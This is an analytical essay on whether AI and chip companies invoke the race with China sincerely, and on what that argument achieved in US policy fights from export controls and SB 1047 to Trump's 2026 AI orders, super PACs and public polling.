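Nvidia's financial interest in Huang's position lies mainly in sales it hopes to make in China. Licensed H200 shipments to customers based there made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, but in May 2025 Huang had put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed to US industry". His second principle, that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, limits Nvidia's sales to China. That limit would cost Nvidia little, because the company could still sell older chips to China and its newest ones almost everywhere else.

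Anthropic sells no chips, so it loses no sales by backing a ban, and its other requests also suited it. Chhabra proposed voluntary standards under which developers would test models before release and publish the results, as most large American developers already did. He expected these standards to make allied countries prefer American models. He also wanted the armed forces to have several competing suppliers of AI. That is sensible advice for a military and would also help OpenAI and Google, but a company trying to win contracts from larger competitors would say the same.

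Nvidia faces a real conflict of interest once Washington has banned a sale. A chip smuggled to Shanghai earns the company as much as one that stays in Texas, but only the chip in Texas helps the national lead. A company that put the lead first would check carefully who its customers were, even when the law didn't require it.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of diverting chips to China, are the main evidence. Chris McGuire reviews them in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). In October 2023 Washington blocked sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a new Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, which became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after that. Megaspeed had no customers or experience of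 running data centres, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because the buyer was, on paper, a Singapore company.

Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, which counts in Nvidia's favour. But Megaspeed kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, and Huang told senators that he couldn't answer for his customers' sales. McGuire calls the affair at least a massive compliance failure, but leaves it to investigators to determine whether Nvidia knew. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

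Huang was late to acknowledge publicly that Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (CBS News, 2026) reports that for years, while building up Nvidia's Chinese business, he said he was certain that nobody was smuggling its chips to China. At the Senate hearing he conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them.

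Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer role and a board committee on export controls. On 30 November, the day before Huang's House interview, it said it would use its tracking software with cloud companies outside the United States, covering more than 100,000 chips. Congress was already investigating when Nvidia took these steps, and a self-interested company would have done the same. The steps may still reduce smuggling, but they are weak evidence of what Nvidia would do if no one were watching.

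Huang said in his written statement that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics. That is hard to reconcile with his argument to investors, made since at least May 2025, that export restrictions strengthened Chinese competitors and weakened American companies. If he understood Nvidia's role well enough to argue that its sales protected America's lead, he had reason to ask where the chips it sold ended up.

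### Congress and the chip bills

The hearing followed reports of an affair between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he had not believed she was a spy and had given her no confidential information. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat were more interested in Nvidia's sales. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits by putting national security at risk.

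Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, agreed with Huang that America was in a race it couldn't afford to lose. But he told Huang that he didn't care how indispensable anyone thought they were, and asked whether "supposedly American companies" could hold such sensitive technology without perpetual oversight. Scott was separating the company from the country, and he treated Nvidia's importance to the national lead as a reason to supervise it more closely.

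Congress had been moving towards tighter controls for months. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing attacked them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as capable as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment, including all of the Dutch company ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines. The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling.

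Opponents of the measures also appealed to American strength. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued for a defence bill without them, on the grounds that Congress should protect American technology without harming the chip industry. The measures would certainly cost chip companies sales, but those lost sales don't show whether the measures would also weaken the country. That depends on Huawei's output and the timing of AI.

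On the day of the hearing, Scott signalled his support for the bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach them to the defence bill, as Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Washington could still license H200 sales case by case. McGuire expected all three bills to pass by the end of the year. In November the administration had issued a rule that requires licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and stops Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips they can't legally buy.

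President Trump was friendlier to Nvidia. He said of Huang, "We have to let him get back to business" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*). During the hearing, he called for a "strong, tough, and concise" investigation and said that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*). By 5 December, Congress had not yet voted on the final bill.

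### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic did face a conflict over its own product. It already barred customers in China from using Claude, but Chinese companies could get around this through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners had their headquarters in China or another restricted region. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese laws could still force such subsidiaries to share data and work with the army and intelligence services. Anthropic also didn't want its models to help Chinese AI platforms win customers abroad.

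Chhabra said the decision put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest", but he gave no figure for the lost sales. An Anthropic executive had told the Financial Times in September that the direct effect on revenue would be in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The company had just announced revenue running at more than $5 billion a year, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of that. This is a real sacrifice, but the company could afford it, having raised $13 billion the same week.

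Anthropic also benefited from the ban. The ban made it somewhat harder for Chinese competitors to train on Claude's outputs, although the three developers that Anthropic later accused of distillation got access through fraudulent accounts. It also improved Anthropic's standing with lawmakers who worried about China. Three months later, in testimony asking for tighter chip controls, Chhabra cited the ban as evidence that the company put the country first.

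He also asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions on every American frontier developer. This request fits both readings. One company's ban does little for the national lead if its former customers can switch to another American model the same day, so anyone who wanted the policy to work would want it to cover every developer. A general ban would also stop competitors from taking the business Anthropic gave up. It is more informative that Anthropic acted first and bore the cost alone for a time, without knowing whether Washington would make the others follow.

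In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He argued that Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier. Taking Gulf money doesn't give China chips, so it didn't directly threaten the democracies' lead over China. But Amodei had proposed an alliance of democracies against autocracies, and here he accepted a benefit to autocrats to protect his company's position. Anyone who credits Anthropic for the sales ban should also hold this memo against it.

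### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

According to Chhabra, no other frontier developer was known to have adopted Anthropic's ownership rule by December 2025. OpenAI had taken a narrower step in July 2024, when it began blocking developers in China from connecting their software to its models. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to customers in China through its own cloud service. Those sales are equally consistent with Smith's view that the race depends on adoption abroad and with Microsoft's commercial interests.

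OpenAI's September 2026 pause in training its most capable models probably set it back against competitors more than any other choice it has made, though the company didn't estimate by how much. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI will let its American competitors gain on it for the sake of safety. It doesn't show that OpenAI would do the same to protect the national lead, because the pause could only have shortened that lead.

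Google's record offers less evidence. It cited the democracies' lead to justify dropping its pledge against weapons work, which also let it compete for more military contracts. Its complaint that export rules overburdened American cloud providers may have been right, but in both cases its view of the national interest matched its business interests. A clearer test would be whether Google turned down a large foreign cloud contract that it could legally sign but that American security officials advised against.

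### Meta's open models

Meta's choice looks more generous. It spent heavily on training its Llama models and then published their weights for anyone to download. In July 2024 Zuckerberg defended this as good for American leadership in his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that keeping American models closed, as some people wanted, wouldn't keep them from China, because models fit on a portable drive and China is good at espionage. He said closed models would mainly deprive American universities, start-ups and allies, while an open American model that developers everywhere built on could keep the country ahead for longer.

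Huang made a related argument in his third principle, that open models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety. He too has a commercial reason to favor open models, because anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it and Nvidia sells them.

Zuckerberg was frank about Meta's interest. He wrote that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away didn't undercut its revenue as it would for a closed developer. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and it gains if outside programmers improve its models and if no competitor can charge it for AI or restrict what it builds. The release therefore cost Meta much less than it would have cost OpenAI or Anthropic, and counts for correspondingly less in the test.

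His point about espionage is weaker than it sounds. If China has, say, a one in five chance of stealing a closed model, publishing the weights makes it certain that China gets the model. Poor security at American companies is a reason to improve that security. Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for models that are no better than what China already has, since publishing those gives away little. By 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so publishing a competitive American one could have won back users abroad while revealing little new to Chinese developers.

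Meta's practice of releasing model weights came into conflict with the American lead in November 2024, when Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said that this broke its terms, and that one outdated model hardly mattered beside China's enormous spending on AI. Days later it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. That helped the American side without Meta giving up anything, and the company kept releasing weights. Its reply about the old model was reasonable, but it wouldn't be for a frontier model.

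In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" as AI approached superintelligence, and gave safety as the reason. Meta's future releases could test whether he favours openness because it keeps America ahead. If he does, Meta should hold back a model that would give China a dangerous new ability, and should keep publishing its other models even if it could make more money by charging for them.

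### Limits of the test

A company's opinions may match its income partly because of whom it attracts. People who think chip sales to China are dangerous are more likely to join Anthropic than Nvidia, and people who think American influence spreads through trade may well choose Nvidia. Some of Anthropic's staff would presumably favour export controls wherever they worked, so the match alone doesn't show that anyone is pretending.

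A costly act can also be an investment. In the opening example, 5% of self-interested companies would turn away profitable customers. If officials reward such gestures with contracts or a hearing for the company's proposals, perhaps 20% would. The act then raises the odds that the company is sincere only to two to one, a probability of 67%. But Anthropic's reward was uncertain. By February 2026 the Pentagon was trying to label it a supply chain risk, so if the company had meant to win goodwill in Washington, it gained little.

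A company that gives up 4% of its revenue for security might not give up 40%, so the sales ban is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would accept a rule that let a competitor overtake it. The ban provides no evidence about how accurately Anthropic estimates the delay a rule would cause.

A company that argues from self-interest may still be right. Huang would profit from sales to China whether or not they slowed Huawei down, and Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competitors whether or not those competitors threatened anyone. When Huang says that export controls help Huawei, a senator can ask how many chips Huawei makes, how many it fails to sell and which machines it lacks, and the answers don't depend on who made the claim.

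## Tracing what the argument did in fights over AI rules

The argument's effect on policy needs its own evidence, separate from whether the argument is sound or sincere, because legislators can drop a bill over a weak argument about China or ignore a strong one.

Suppose an executive warns a governor that a safety bill will help China, and the governor vetoes it. To argue that the warning caused the veto, a reader would have to show that it reached the governor before she decided, and that she hadn't already been planning to veto the bill. It would help if she gave the lead over China as her reason. The reader would also have to rule out other explanations, such as the bill's cost to the state, pressure from her party or a long-standing dislike of regulation.

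Political scientists call this kind of reconstruction process tracing. They distinguish evidence that a causal claim requires from evidence that nearly proves it. Timing is the first kind. A phone call can't have caused a decision made before it, but an earlier call proves little because governors get many calls. A private note in which the governor wrote that she had meant to sign until she heard about China would be close to proof. Public statements are somewhere in between. They are weaker evidence than the note because politicians choose reasons that sound good, and one who was doing a donor a favour might claim to be protecting the country's lead.

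Rules that passed despite the argument matter too, because someone who studies only the rules that failed will find that somebody mentioned China in the debate over most of them, and may conclude that this is why they failed.

### Two studies of how the argument spread

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, follows the idea of an AI race with China from 2017 to 2025. The researchers trace how technology companies used the idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and what they wanted, from export controls and military contracts to lighter regulation. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws mostly on the study, describes how the race was used to argue for different policies over time.

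Defence contractors were among the early users of this argument. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won large contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. This is consistent with successful lobbying, but generals who had watched AI improve might have asked for the money anyway.

Under President Biden, officials cited the race with China to justify restricting its access to advanced chips. Jason Matheny, who had worked on the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on AI, and Tarun Chhabra, now at Anthropic, were among the officials behind the October 2022 controls. Tracing officials like these can show whether people brought the idea with them into government, which would be better evidence of its influence than a similar phrase in two documents.

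President Trump kept the premise that America is in a race with China but changed the policy. He revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, the same day that DeepSeek released R1, and David Sacks said the Chinese model showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. The administration's 2025 plan discouraged state AI rules and put more weight on selling American technology abroad. The two administrations drew nearly opposite policies from the same premise, so belief in a race can't by itself explain either policy. Liu attributes the difference to who had access to each president. Eric Schmidt and think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, helped shape Biden's approach. Trump's AI advisers came largely from venture capital, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz. Liu discloses that the foundation, since renamed Coefficient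 Giving, is also Transformer's main funder.

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this, compare the industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated a foreign threat. Evidence from China gives the claim some support. China's AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing hasn't brought the country's computing power under central control, as a crash programme would probably require.

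But the claim covers only a race to superintelligence. China competes openly in chips, weapons and the everyday use of AI, and American officials had reasons to worry about that before any executive spoke to them. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account also does not necessarily conflict with that of He and Heeks, who emphasised officials and policy commentators, because Matheny, Chhabra and Schmidt all worked both for government and for organisations that advise or supply it.

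*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines a much smaller body of evidence in more detail. Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses and senators often expressed three ideas: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies' AI serves American values. She calls the last idea "AI nationalism".

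Leach shows senators repeating witnesses' claims about the benefits of AI without their caveats. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". We would expect this if testimony influenced senators, but Blumenthal could have heard the same claim in many other places.

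The evidence on China is weaker. Leach writes that industry representatives linked unrestricted development to American values, and that senators then took up the link. Her main examples are William Dally of Nvidia, who wanted to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons, who worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values. But Coons spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and she lists Dally as a witness at the third, that September, so in these examples the senator raised the subject first. Coons also wanted AI to strengthen open societies, which is compatible with regulating AI.

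Leach doesn't count how often each theme appeared, and her figures for the industry's share of the witnesses don't quite match. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her full list has 21 people, eight of whom worked for technology companies at the time. Her study is good evidence that senators and executives talked about AI in similar terms, but it can't show who persuaded whom.

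### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions before releasing them. Opponents invoked China in public. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and asked Californians to contact their state legislators.

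In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, dated 21 August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He also argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models because AI mattered so much to national security and competitiveness. Only part of this concerns the national lead. An engineer who moves from San Francisco to Austin reduces California's tax revenue but doesn't help China. A strict federal law would have met Kwon's call for federal regulation and Lehane's later complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

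The campaign failed to persuade the legislature, which passed the bill about a week after OpenAI's letter. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, which didn't mention China, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while holding back innovation.

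So Newsom never repeated the argument, and several other explanations for his veto fit what he did say. He opened his veto message by praising California's AI industry, which by his count includes 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had opposed the bill, SB 1047, and researchers and start-up founders had warned about its effect on open models. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that mainly requires disclosure. China was at least as strong a competitor by then, so he seems to have objected more to the contents of SB 1047 than to regulating frontier developers at all. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the China argument is powerful, although people often describe the campaign against SB 1047 as one of the argument's successes.

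### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Executives making the argument had a friendlier audience in 2025, when Congress considered blocking state AI laws. At the Senate hearing of 8 May where Altman and Smith testified, the Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, said that America had to beat China in the AI race. Abiri notes that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Two weeks later, the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

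Cruz championed the ban in the Senate, where he tied it to federal money for broadband, and Cantwell worked to defeat it. In May they had described the competition with China in almost the same words, so nobody could have predicted from those words which side either would take in June.

The ban's opponents had other concerns. Forty state attorneys general objected to it, and so did seventeen Republican governors, who didn't want Congress to take away their states' power to legislate. Parents' groups feared losing laws that protected children online. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to keep her state's law against copying musicians' voices. She negotiated a shorter ban with Cruz, then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July.

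That count exaggerates the defeat, because the ban was going to lose once the deal had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Its passage through the House is also poor evidence that the argument had worked there, because members were voting on taxes and spending, and at least one said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban. Still, senators had heard for two months that state laws would help China, and most of them sided with the states.

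Supporters of preemption then had more success with the president. In November Trump wrote that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced fifty sets of state rules. When Congress again declined to act, he signed an executive order in December in which he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this gave the companies much less than a ban passed by Congress would have.

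### The order Trump put off in May 2026

The best evidence of the argument's influence is a signing ceremony that the White House called off in May 2026. On Wednesday 20 May, it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity the next afternoon. It cancelled on Thursday morning, about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way. Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

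Most of the leaked draft that he had declined to sign would have had the government protect its own computer systems, hire more security staff and help coordinate repairs to software flaws, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). The draft also contained the same voluntary review of models and promise of no mandatory licences as the June order, but it allowed officials access to models up to 90 days before release.

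That morning Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, called Trump and warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt America in its race with China, according to Politico (Pigman 2026, *Who killed Trump's AI order?*). Officials had believed Sacks supported the order. He began to raise concerns only the night before, mainly that a later administration could make the voluntary review compulsory.

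Accounts differ about who else called in time to matter:

- The Washington Post reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg had together talked Trump out of signing.
- Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.
- Musk called the Post's account false. He said that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign.
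- Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision.
- Semafor reported, from unnamed sources, that Musk and the others succeeded by appealing to allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

If Musk and Meta are right, those two conversations with Trump can't have caused the postponement, though messages passed through White House staff still could have. Nobody seems to dispute that Sacks called first.

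So the argument reached the president before he decided, he changed course within hours, and he gave the same reason in public. This is better evidence than exists for any of the other three fights, but it doesn't show that the China argument persuaded him. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Earlier that month, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett had floated a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him for it. Some in the White House were therefore hostile to anything resembling a licence before Sacks called. The order also drew practical complaints, including confusion about why the Treasury would have a leading role in fixing software flaws.

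The argument's influence is also hard to separate from that of the person who made it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary reviews. Two of the companies at the front of the supposed race didn't think the order would lose it, but Trump gave their view less weight that morning than that of Sacks, a former adviser. If Sacks had complained only about bureaucracy, Trump might still have backed off and given a different reason.

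The argument had some substance in this case. A 90-day wait would be a large part of a lead of three to eight months. Frazier and Rozenshtein support the order but accept that the wait is a real drawback, since a company that takes part releases its model later than one that doesn't. They also report a doubt that the government's testers could keep up, because developers had recently released six models in three months. But the review was voluntary and delayed only release, not development, and the argument can't explain why Trump also put off repairing the government's own computers.

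Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days later. The main change cut the early-access period from 90 days to 30. Technology companies had already been pushing for 14 days, so ordinary bargaining might have produced 30 without anyone mentioning China. At most, the argument delayed the order by less than two weeks and took 60 days off a voluntary wait. It didn't prevent the administration from forcing Anthropic's best models off the market in the name of security ten days after the signing.

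### The answer to the pacing essays

There was a similar fight in the autumn over a larger proposal. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily to plan possible guardrails for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). One idea was a national regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

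Zuckerberg objected to the plan in a call with Trump during the week of 17 August. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing Business Insider, adds that Trump placed the call and that Zuckerberg didn't ask him to drop the idea. Zuckerberg wanted the regulator's members to share Trump's light-touch approach. The call came almost four weeks before Amodei published his first essay on pacing, so the resistance to a regulator didn't begin as a reply to him.

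In September, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang took their worries about planned restrictions directly to Trump, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TRT Haber. Duprey (2026), in *Gang of 3*, writes that the three made separate calls and that the proposed oversight body then quietly disappeared. He attributes the calls to the hundreds of billions of dollars the three had committed to AI infrastructure.

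These reports show that the callers had access and roughly when they used it, but not whether they talked about China. They may well have, since Zuckerberg had made the China argument in his August essay and Huang had made it for years. Trump did cite China when he rejected a coordinated slowdown that month, but he had given the same reason in May and didn't need anyone to remind him of it. He and his allies also had objections unrelated to China.

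Some of the oversight plan also survived. On 29 September Trump gathered the industry's leaders at the White House, where six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (James, 2026, *Trump Swats Down AI Regulation, Urges ‘Tremendous Self-Policing’ Among ‘Super Intelligence’ Companies*). He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

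Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Independent audits have something in common with the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan, but nothing in the terms resembles his second step, an agreed limit on the rate of unchecked progress, which is the part that conflicts with a race. This is roughly the result one would expect if the China argument had influenced Trump, but also if he simply disliked binding rules and wanted more data centres, which he promoted at the same meeting.

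Trump's position on China helps a little to tell these explanations apart. If he opposed slowing down only because China would carry on, he should have been interested in an agreement for both countries to slow. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he turned down such cooperation within days of hosting Xi Jinping in Washington, even though their summit had made progress. This suggests that the race wasn't his only objection, though he may also have doubted that anyone could verify what China did.

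Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, wrote in mid-November that the US and Chinese presidents were expected to continue their discussions about AI that week at a summit in Shenzhen. In early December, it was too soon to say how the argument would affect the legislation that Amodei had outlined on 30 November.

### Counting the losses

The argument has a less impressive record than any one of the four fights might suggest, once they are compared with other recent decisions on AI rules.

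| Decision | Who decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Governor | Vetoed |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Senate | Removed from the budget bill |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Legislature and governor | Became law |
| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | President | Signed |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Legislature and governor | Became law in a weaker form |
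| Voluntary review of models, May and June 2026 | President | Signed late, with a shorter window |
| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | Legislature and governor | Became law |
| National oversight of frontier AI, September 2026 | President | Voluntary accord, with a board planned |

Opponents of regulation lost the vote on the federal ban on state AI rules, and all three states passed frontier laws despite years of warnings that such rules would help China. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month that Trump ordered his lawyers to challenge similar laws. The opponents had more success with Trump, who was already sympathetic and could act alone, than where many legislators had to vote and where governors and attorneys general had their own powers to protect.

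Eight decisions are too few to prove a pattern, and several of them influenced each other. The companies also pressed the argument harder in some fights than in others. The passage of the Illinois bill was a defeat for the general claim that such laws endanger the lead, but hardly for OpenAI's use of the China argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

Counting laws can also hide influence over their content. SB 53 is much lighter than SB 1047, and New York's governor had the RAISE Act cut back to look more like California's law before she signed it. Legislators who expect a veto or a hostile campaign may leave out the strictest duties from the start. If fear of China contributed to that caution, the argument had some effect even in states where it appears to have failed. Early drafts and legislators' correspondence, unlike the final votes, could show whether fear of China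 contributed.

The argument has also worked against companies. Because of it, Congress came close to tightening limits on chip sales over Nvidia's objections, and some of the officials who use it want more oversight at home. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in the spring of 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. In May he was reportedly among those who wanted Trump to sign the order on model reviews.

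### Super PACs and the midterms

Companies and investors also used the argument in elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It raised more than $100 million. Transformer reports that it promised to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own, one for AI policy in California and one for candidates in other states.

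The second half of Leading the Future's promise summarizes the merged argument. By that argument, a policy that slows the industry counts as helping China, and a candidate who supports the policy counts as opposing America's lead. Read literally, the promise could equally commit the group to fighting candidates who want to sell advanced chips to China. Comparing its spending on candidates who differ over chip exports with its spending on those who differ over safety laws would show which part of the promise the group takes seriously.

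The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, makes the same case outside elections. In 2025 it ran television and Facebook advertisements about the AI race that asked Americans to "protect America's competitive edge". Doug Kelly, its chief executive, said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. In 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, Kelly said that Chinese propaganda was trying to turn Americans against data centres and that politicians like Sanders were walking right into it. This version of the China argument casts doubt on the loyalty, or at least the judgement, of the people who propose a rule, and no longer concerns how long the rule would delay anyone.

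A super PAC can affect policy even if its advertisements persuade nobody. A legislator who knows that a group has $100 million to spend on defeating supporters of AI regulation may avoid the subject, whatever the group says about China. To separate the effect of the message from that of the money, a researcher would need districts where the same group spent similar amounts on different messages.

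### Whether voters accept the trade

Polls suggest that the public would not put staying ahead of China first, although executives who cite China often speak as if it would. Few of the polls test that trade-off directly.

On 22 May 2026, the day after Trump postponed his order, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a poll of Republican voters. In it, 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. Kahn, who reports the results, gives neither the exact wording nor the number of people asked. As he describes them, the questions also mentioned no trade-offs, and most people will support a safety test if they aren't told what they would give up for it. The 87% result is still a difficulty for anyone who thinks that security and regulation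 conflict, because those voters supported a power to regulate for the sake of security.

More than sixty conservative figures, including the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking Trump to test and approve powerful models before release. They belong to the part of his coalition that is usually most hostile to China.

Gallup asked the public about a trade-off more directly in April and May 2025, in a survey of more than 3,000 American adults run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China. Given two options, 80% chose for the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose for it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have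 more advanced AI than other countries.

Many of the same people must have given both answers, since the two groups add up to well over 100%. They want both the lead and the rules, and they may not believe that the rules would make them lose the lead. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe found a similar pattern in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, who on average mildly supported both investing more in military AI and working with China to avoid an arms race.

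Gallup's question is a limited test of the merged argument, because it didn't mention China and "more slowly" could mean a week or ten years. Someone who accepts a slightly slower America might answer differently if the alternative were a Chinese lead. Asking whether people would accept Chinese dominance just to have more paperwork would be equally unhelpful, because it assumes the answer to the question legislators have to settle.

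An experiment could measure how much the argument changes support for a safety law. Researchers would describe the same law to everyone, tell a random half that opponents say it would help China catch up, and compare support in the two groups. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 75%, they would need about 1,100 people in each group. A third group could hear the opponents' claim along with a specific estimate, for example that the law would shorten an eight-month lead by a week. If support in that group was back near 80%, that would suggest the argument persuades people mainly when nobody says how much of the lead is at stake.
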